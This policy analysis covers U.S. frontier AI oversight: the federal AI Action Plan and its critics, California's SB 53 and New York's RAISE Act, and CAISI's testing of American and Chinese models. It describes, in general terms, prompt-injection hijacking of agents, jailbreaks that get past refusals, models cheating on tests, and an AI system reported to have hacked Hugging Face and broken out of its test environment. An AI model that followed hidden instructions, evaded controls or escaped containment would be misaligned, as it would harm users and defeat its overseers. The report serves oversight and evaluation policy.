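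Industry influence is harder to separate from the forecast, because the events in *AI 2027* depend on it. Tech leaders talk the president out of nationalisation in February, and by July OpenBrain has enough support in the White House to defeat its rivals' call for regulation. Even the merger in November goes through only because the heads of the other companies accept token payments and agree not to sue, in return for a place in the new project. Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that without this cooperation, seizing the data centres would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Biden had used the same law, the Defense Production Act, only to collect reports from developers, and critics already thought that went too far.

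One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement drew the opposite conclusion from the politics, asking why a president wouldn't just take over the companies once voters and Congress were frightened of them. The reader thought the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations provided the legal authority, and complained that *AI 2040* had left out this possibility.

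## The critics' case: the plan asked too little of developers, or the wrong things

Many critics of the plan wanted more than its invitations to developers but less than a government takeover. They fell into two camps. Security and safety analysts, joined by Anthropic, liked much of the plan but wanted more domestic oversight of developers, and some wanted legal duties to disclose risks or test models. Labour, consumer and civil liberties groups rejected most of it as a gift to large companies and a threat to free speech and state law.

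### The case for binding duties

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, got much of what it had asked for. Its March submission to the White House, *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), requested security standards for model weights, classified threat briefings for developers and a federal centre to evaluate models. On testing, it asked only for a single government contact to arrange voluntary tests. After the launch, IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* listed six of its priorities that appeared in the plan, including model evaluations led by CAISI.

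In a collection of reactions, IAPS staff still found gaps in the plan. Oscar Delaney wrote that it provided for meaningful oversight of foreign AI but was "relatively light on transparency from domestic AI developers". Delaney was concerned about the models that American companies use internally, which are ahead of their adversaries' models. Tests timed to a model's release can miss these, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. Delaney suggested legal protection for whistleblowers as a simple first step. Jenny Marron pointed out that the three companion orders all promoted AI, and none put the plan's security measures into effect. Marron doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would get to those measures without a further push.

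Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took a similar view. Its president, Brad Carson, thought the plan would increase oversight while avoiding hard rules, according to statements Iyer (2025) compiled in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. The group's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compared the proposed evaluation system to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals. That comparison makes the plan sound stricter than it was, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market and the plan gave no agency that power over a model.

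Bullock listed ten things to like about the plan and did not call for new duties on developers, but wanted the government to have the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against dangerous models. *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025), an article from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, praised the cuts to red tape but said that poorly understood models, among other risks, might need more federal involvement.

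Anthropic made the clearest request for a legal duty. In its March submission, Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It argued that if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. It asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute so that officials would first have the means to produce and weigh such evidence. It also offered some evidence of risk, reporting that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development.

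Four months later, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the sections on testing, interpretability (research into how models work inside) and infrastructure, but called on the White House to do more on transparency. It argued that developers should have to report publicly on their safety tests and what their models can do, ideally under a single national standard.

The best argument for a disclosure duty is that it would place little extra burden on responsible companies. Anthropic noted that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntary safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks. But a company can abandon a voluntary framework under competitive pressure, and a rival may never adopt one. Disclosure would also help a government that isn't sure what rules it needs, because officials could learn more before choosing. *Trust but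 Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Anthropic had an interest in this, because a rule that made its rivals do what it already did would have removed a competitive disadvantage. Sacks later accused the company of trying to capture its regulators. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to such criticism in a statement, pointing out that the company had publicly praised the plan and held a $200 million defence agreement.

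### The case against a gift to industry

On 22 July 2025, the day before the White House published its plan, the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched a "People's AI Action Plan". The coalition included the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East, and consumer, environmental and civil rights groups. Its plan was a joint statement of aims, such as stable jobs, clean energy and relief from "tech monopolies", and left the detailed policies to the members' own work.

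The coalition's main charge was that technology companies had written the government's policy. Eight of the largest spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to a count by the nonprofit Issue One, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta alone spent $13.8 million and had 86 lobbyists. These figures show how hard the companies lobbied, but not how much they influenced the plan. The coalition also made its charge before it had seen the plan, which ended up giving the companies only part of what they had asked for.

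The groups had a stronger argument about who is harmed. Employers, hospitals, landlords and police forces use AI to make decisions about people who never chose it and may not know about it. Those people depend on regulators and courts, and the groups thought the plan weakened both. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to the review of Federal Trade Commission cases on the grounds that it would put business interests ahead of consumer protection. *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, made a similar case. The Consumer Federation of America called the plan "deregulation at all costs".

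Consumer Reports warned, in Iyer's compilation, that states couldn't tell which laws would count as burdensome or which federal funds they might lose. Bullock was less worried because it was hard to find any significant federal AI funding for states to lose. The plan's wording supported Bullock, but Consumer Reports better anticipated later policy. In December 2025, Trump threatened states' broadband money and set up a task force to sue them.

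Civil liberties groups also worried about free speech. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the government may choose which AI services it buys, but may not use its purchases to punish a company for offering other customers ideas that officials dislike. The ACLU objected to the plan's proposal to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guide to managing AI risks. It thought this could stop developers from considering discrimination at all. That seems too strong, since the guide is voluntary, but companies that did check for discrimination would lose official guidance on how to do it.

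### What a binding law looks like: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have both passed laws close to what the first camp wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that he had vetoed a year earlier (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

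New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers narrow it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the act with California's wording. They also dropped a separate test based on training cost, with a threshold that MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) puts at $100 million.

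The details below come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning | Same |
| Companies with the full set of duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same |
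| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
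| Registration | None | Statement every two years naming major owners, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblowers | New protection for staff who handle safety risks | No provision |

Both laws concern "catastrophic risk", which means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

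A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. This partly closes the gap that Delaney identified. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

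Neither law sets a safety standard for models or requires outside testing. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them. A company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. The laws limit this by listing ten subjects that every framework must address, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. New York's regulators can add reporting requirements.

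### The first year of SB 53

After OpenAI's system hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Many people would have expected the law to cover it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original one.

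The reason is probably the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four. New York copied the definition, so its shorter deadline wouldn't have helped.

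Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened California's bill under industry pressure and gave up provisions on liability. Winshell (2025) also found, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that late amendments narrowed the law's new whistleblower protection, which covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other staff can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but they have less protection if they report something dangerous but legal.

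California is considering stronger rules. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). California has also created a system of state-approved auditors, though developers don't have to use them. Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

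Singer and colleagues still consider SB 53 a critical first step, but they want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Their advisers included Dean Ball, the main drafter of the federal plan.

### Replies from the administration and industry

The administration's main objection to laws like these was that companies need one light national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones" (the December 2025 order, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine). This objection is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since a developer that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the other. Both laws also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The objection would be stronger if New York's regulators added many requirements of their own or if more states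 passed different laws.

Trade groups defended the plan more broadly. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, in Iyer's compilation, accused the Biden administration of trying to "command and control" the industry and blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weak technology sector. Europe's experience is weak evidence about a duty to publish safety reports, which is far narrower than European regulation as a whole. Josh Landau of the Computer & Communications Industry Association noted that the plan did give agencies work on AI security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the plan but urged Congress to act, because a later president could easily undo much of it. IAPS staff also wanted legislation, but for different purposes.

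### Where the critics disagree

The two camps disagree most sharply about the race with China. IAPS and Anthropic accept that the United States should stay ahead, and both wanted tighter controls on chip exports. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, regards the race as an excuse. AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* quotes her as saying that whenever people ask about jobs, water or children, the industry replies "But what about China?" Two IAPS researchers took a position in between, warning that talk of a race plays down the danger to both countries from AI outside human control.

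The critics also disagree about how much AI there should be. Anthropic asked the government to help build 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for the industry by 2027 and to give AI tools to almost every federal worker who handles text or data. The People's AI Action Plan coalition holds that society should never use some AI technologies. Its members include Memphis Community Against Pollution, whose director blamed data centres for environmental damage.

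The two camps sometimes overlap. The Center for Democracy & Technology belongs to the coalition, yet it welcomed the plan's work on evaluations and security. Both camps opposed the threat to state funding.

The critics would probably accept different bargains in Congress. Anthropic prefers a national standard and defends state laws mainly in case the federal government fails to act. The ACLU wants states to stay free to protect people from biased AI in hiring, health care and policing. The House draft of June 2026 would give Anthropic's camp much of what it wanted, since it pairs relief from state laws with federal duties. The ACLU's camp would gain little, although state rules on how employers and hospitals use AI might survive.

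## Does voluntary testing tell the government enough about American models?

The White House, the large developers and many of the plan's critics agreed that the federal government should be able to test frontier models, but disagreed about whether companies should be free to refuse. The White House made testing voluntary and assigned it to CAISI. Participating developers have given CAISI substantial access, including to models with some of their protections switched off. But CAISI has no right to see any model before its release, and by November 2026 it had only $10 million a year and no permanent director.

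### The mandate

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the office on 3 June 2025, he presented the change as a break with the past and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the tasks listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the core of the old institute's work. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. Its focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" seems to leave less room for speculative dangers, such as a model that works against its own developer.

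Lutnick also told CAISI to help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This made CAISI responsible for both looking for faults in these companies' products and defending their interests abroad.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuity. In a statement MacKenzie quotes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said lawmakers now had to give the office enough resources and authority.

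Seven weeks later, the plan made CAISI the lead agency for evaluating frontier models for cyber and CBRNE risks, in partnership with their developers. The White House also wanted CAISI and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. On a December 2025 recruitment page, CAISI said the plan had given it seventeen tasks, from security research to voluntary standards.

### How a test works

CAISI evaluates models before deployment under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the office that is now CAISI access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It announced the agreements with those three companies on 5 May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs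 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which did not include Meta. Axios reported that the new agreements allow for joint research and for tests before and after release.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Rozen reported for Reuters that the old link first produced an error message and then led to CAISI's home page. The agreements may well have continued unchanged, but it was odd to remove the announcement so soon.

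The developer then gives the testers access to a model, which it can do through its own servers so that the weights never leave the company. The version they get matters because developers usually protect a product both by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by adding separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Testers need the filters off to find out what the model can do, and on to find out how well the product is protected.

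CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes both arrangements, because CAISI ran American models for comparison. It measured the abilities of three American models with their filters off, and tested safeguards with the settings the public gets. Since the public versions have the filters on, CAISI presumably needed the developers' help to turn them off. Even then, the models kept their trained refusals. A thief who stole the weights and removed those refusals might get more out of a model than CAISI did.

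The report also gives a good idea of what the tests involve:

- To measure hacking ability, CAISI gives a model a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 41 such flaws, and the score depends on how far the attacks get.
- To measure how easily an outsider can take control of an AI agent, CAISI sets the model to work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. Testers hide malicious instructions in this material and see whether the model follows them. Some of the attacks come from public sources, and an automated system tailors others to the model.
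- To test safeguards, CAISI sends 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose. It then repeats them with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, choosing the most effective of 30 public ones for each model.

Finally, CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix. The tests have no pass mark, and a company can release a model regardless of the results.

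A company can also decline the tests without penalty or delay. CAISI could still examine the product after release, as any customer could, but it would have to work through the filters, and the public would already be using the model. CAISI might never see models that a company uses only internally, which was one of the gaps IAPS staff had found in the plan.

### What the tests found

The most detailed public accounts of tests on American models date from the end of 2024, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute. It and its British counterpart evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public. They noted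 that other AI systems had the same weakness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described what they had learned from later tests. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take over the session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic had given the American and British testers early versions of its safeguards, and it rebuilt part of the safeguard system after the testers found a general way around it.

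These are good results for a voluntary arrangement. The testers found faults the companies had missed, and the companies fixed them quickly. But CAISI, which had received early access, found the ChatGPT Agent flaws when the product was already on sale. The companies also chose which findings to describe, and they had little reason to publicise any warning they had ignored.

The July 2026 report on the Chinese model also includes more recent scores for American models. The table includes two models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, GPT-5.5. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

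| CAISI's test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 57% | 41% | 38% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 66% | 71% | 48% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 80% | 78% | 61% |

Mythos Preview was clearly the best at building attacks. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the hacking challenges, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. An official who saw only one of these tests might worry about the wrong model.

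Britain's AI Security Institute had already published evaluations of both models' hacking abilities. It found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, though anyone could use GPT-5.5, as Willison noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (2026). The British government therefore told the public about the strongest American models in April, about three months before CAISI released its own scores as background to a report on a Chinese model.

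Test scores also have limits that better access wouldn't remove. CAISI's results on a common software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and token budgets. Models can also cheat, and in December CAISI published a write-up, based partly on its own experience, of how they do this in tests of agents.

### The wider research programme

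The White House expected CAISI to learn from more than tests on finished models. It wanted CAISI, the National Science Foundation and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) to prioritize interpretability, AI control (keeping systems under human control) and robustness against attack. It also wanted a national "ecosystem" for evaluations, so that agencies and researchers could test AI systems themselves.

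The evaluation work produced more visible results than the interpretability work. In its January 2026 briefing paper, the House Science Committee cited up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories and $152 million, including $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, for open scientific models. It reported no comparable project on interpretability. Five months later, the committee added interpretability research to its bill on CAISI.

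NIST published a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release and the problems they run into. CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and arranged to help the General Services Administration evaluate models during federal purchasing. In July 2026 NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

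The most relevant product for CBRNE risks is DualChem, a test of chemistry knowledge that Scale AI published in October 2026. Scale developed it with CAISI, which chose the subject. Experts wrote its 600 questions, which cover knowledge that could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models often judged the danger of a question differently from the experts. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such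 pattern.

That finding is useful evidence about safeguards, but weaker evidence about how much a model would help a novice make something dangerous, because measuring that requires a comparison with what the same person could do without the model. DualChem was also slow to arrive. It was the first test from the partnership that Scale and the government announced in February 2025, and it took 20 months, during which several generations of models came out. Relying on Scale has another drawback because Meta, itself a frontier developer, bought 49% of the company in June 2025.

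### Money and leadership

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. According to ABC News, that is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It works out to less than $600,000 for each of the seventeen tasks in the plan.

Almost everyone involved thought the office had too few resources. Michael Kratsios told lawmakers that it would benefit from more, and Representative Obernolte estimated that it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's summary of its coverage of the *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI also called for more money and support. Its request suggests that it wasn't trying to avoid scrutiny, although a respected government test could also help it sell its models and argue against stricter rules.

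CAISI's leadership was even less stable than its funding. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. Axios reported that he was in the job for four days. According to Mitchell, Burns was still completing the paperwork when the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

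A department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic, Burns's last employer, was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. It is not known whether Burns lost the job because of this dispute. There was a reasonable argument against appointing him, since he would have been testing the models of two recent employers, but the department must have known where he had worked when it chose him.

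Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and other staff have left. Turnover hurts a voluntary system more than it would an inspectorate with legal powers, because a company has to trust the people to whom it shows an unreleased model.

### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order the week before, and it set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. CAISI would continue to test models and share its results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo covered it in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible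 Time*.

The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed account of where a model's safeguards fail could help an attacker, but testers can publish results without that detail. The joint reports of 2024 gave scores and described weaknesses in general terms, and the British institute continued to publish in 2026.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He also wanted the National Security Agency involved, so his proposal combined openness with security expertise.

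CAISI still released some work during the pause. Its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so it came out more than a month after the instruction. But in August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and by November the reports had not resumed.

Officials could still read the results, so the halt matters less for what the government knows than for everyone who has to judge the system from outside. A state legislator deciding whether to require independent tests can't tell whether the voluntary ones work, and neither can most members of Congress.

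### Closer to the White House

CAISI has never been independent of the administration. The Commerce Department gave it its first two names, and the commerce secretary can change its tasks. No statute protects its director. But it had some distance from the president's own staff, and that distance shrank during 2026.

Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were the two White House officials whom Lutnick had invited in about April to help manage the office. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to them, according to the story in The Information that Reuters summarised. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Cairncross was also among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing.

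Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November, that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Both are possible. Reporting to the White House could get warnings about dangerous models to people who can act on them, but it may also make CAISI's staff reluctant to raise warnings that officials promoting American AI don't want to hear.

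The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted the administration's ability to oversee AI at all. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), it cited agency cuts, contradictory impulses on regulation and susceptibility to outside interests.

The change of name to CAISSI is weak evidence about any of this, because it followed an order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

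### The bill to put CAISI into law

Obernolte's bill would give the office its own statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Representative Trahan said it would put scientists and security experts at the centre of the national response, according to Inside Lowell's *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities*.

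The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would make the voluntary system more secure without making it compulsory. The draft of 16 June would let the office make agreements with developers for classified and unclassified tests, but would give it no power to write or enforce rules. The office's director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and would be allowed, but not required, to publish evaluations.

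In return, the office would need developers' consent to make public what they shared, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the related activity. These protections would encourage companies to be frank. But if a developer's own data revealed a serious danger, officials might have to prove the danger again from other evidence before they could regulate it.

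The draft authorised $20 million a year and let the office hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, Roll Call reported. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, thought even the larger sum might be too low (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Members did add work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research.

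The draft would not have prevented the events of April. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The statute would expire after five years.

### Trust or legal powers

The main argument for keeping tests voluntary is that the government may learn more from them. A company that trusts the testers may give them unfinished safeguards and explain how a product works. This kind of help is hard to compel by law because officials don't know what to ask for. The testers can also change their methods as soon as models change. A legal requirement would have to define the models it covers and, if it could stop a release, set a pass mark. Nobody has a good pass mark for hacking, because the same ability helps both attackers and the people who repair flaws to find them.

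Another argument for voluntary testing is that the companies have mostly cooperated. By May 2026, five large developers had signed agreements without any threat of a penalty.

Voluntary testing lets developers withhold the models the government most needs to see. A company that is behind its rivals, or that knows its safeguards are poor, has the strongest reason to skip the tests or hand over a model too late for proper testing, even if it has signed an agreement. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, and two months later the administration had not explained how it would monitor that one either.

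The Associated Press compared CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal standards, so they don't need the agency's approval before selling it. The agency's power comes from setting those standards and ordering recalls. A similar system for AI would let companies release models freely and let the government act on what it found afterwards. It would work badly for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and for harms that happen within days of release.

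Legal powers would also make CAISI's lack of independence matter more. An administration that could delay releases could favour one company over another, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives developers a reason to worry about that. Congress could avoid much of this problem by giving CAISI access to models for a fixed period before release, but no say over the release. Developers would also have to provide access to models they use only internally. The government would then get information even from unwilling companies, though perhaps less of the informal help that led to the discovery of the flaws in 2025.

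The government currently seems to learn a fair amount from voluntary testing about what participating companies' models can do. There is much less evidence that it learns this in time, or that a warning would change a company's plans. CAISI could settle both points with fairly simple records. For each major release, it would note whether it had access, for how many days and to which version, what serious problems it found, and whether the developer fixed them before release. It would later add any serious incidents and whether it had tested for that kind of behaviour. The OpenAI system that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 would be an obvious case to include.

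If a year or two of these records showed that every frontier developer gave early access and fixed problems promptly, a legal duty would add little. If they showed untested models, last-minute access or ignored warnings, the case for a legal duty would be strong. CAISI could publish the totals without naming companies or describing flaws, but the House bill would leave that decision to the director.

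## What do the government's tests of Chinese models show?

CAISI needs a developer's help to get access to an unreleased American model, but anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published five evaluations of Chinese models, one jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Chinese models were generally some months behind the best American ones and usually more likely to help with dangerous requests. CAISI has not publicly reported a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and can trigger later.

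### What the plan asked for

The White House made four requests about foreign models:

- CAISI should study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".
- CAISI and the national security agencies should look for security weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence wherever Americans use adversaries' AI, including in critical infrastructure.
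- The same evaluations should compare American and foreign capabilities and track the use of foreign systems.
- The intelligence agencies, CAISI, the Energy Department and two White House bodies should collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

None of this is a direct request to American companies. But the White House also described the risks in American models as a likely preview of what adversaries would soon have, so the usefulness of the voluntary tests depends partly on how far behind China is. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, then when CAISI finds a dangerous ability in a new American model, the government has about eight months to prepare before a Chinese model has it too.

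### The five evaluations

The first evaluation covered three models from DeepSeek, the company whose cheap R1 model startled the technology industry in January 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested them and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the benchmarks, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks.

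In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow hidden instructions than agents running on American models. In simulations, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The later evaluations covered another DeepSeek model and models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM.

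| | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main American comparisons | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Unnamed leading models |
| Capability tests | 13 benchmarks | 8 benchmarks | 9 benchmarks | 9 benchmarks | 41 hacking tasks; 10 attempts at a network attack |
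| Capability | Behind on almost every benchmark | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | About 8 months behind | Level with a model 6 months older | Well behind in hacking |
| Cost | One American model 35% cheaper | Not reported | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hijacking and misuse | Much weaker than American models | Not reported | Not reported | Mixed | Did not block hacking |
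| Censorship | Four times as many party narratives | High in Chinese, low in English | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

CAISI has published nothing on censorship since December 2025, although this was the only one of the four requests that mentioned publication.

### The size of the gap

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. It used item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty.

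CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between those results and CAISI's. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, within a few points of GPT-5.5, because such tests have become too easy to separate good models. It did much worse on rewriting programs in another language (44% against 78%) and on abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). Both tests are private or nearly private, which makes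 it harder for a developer to train on the answers. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. One weakness is that CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on a hacking benchmark from only part of the test.

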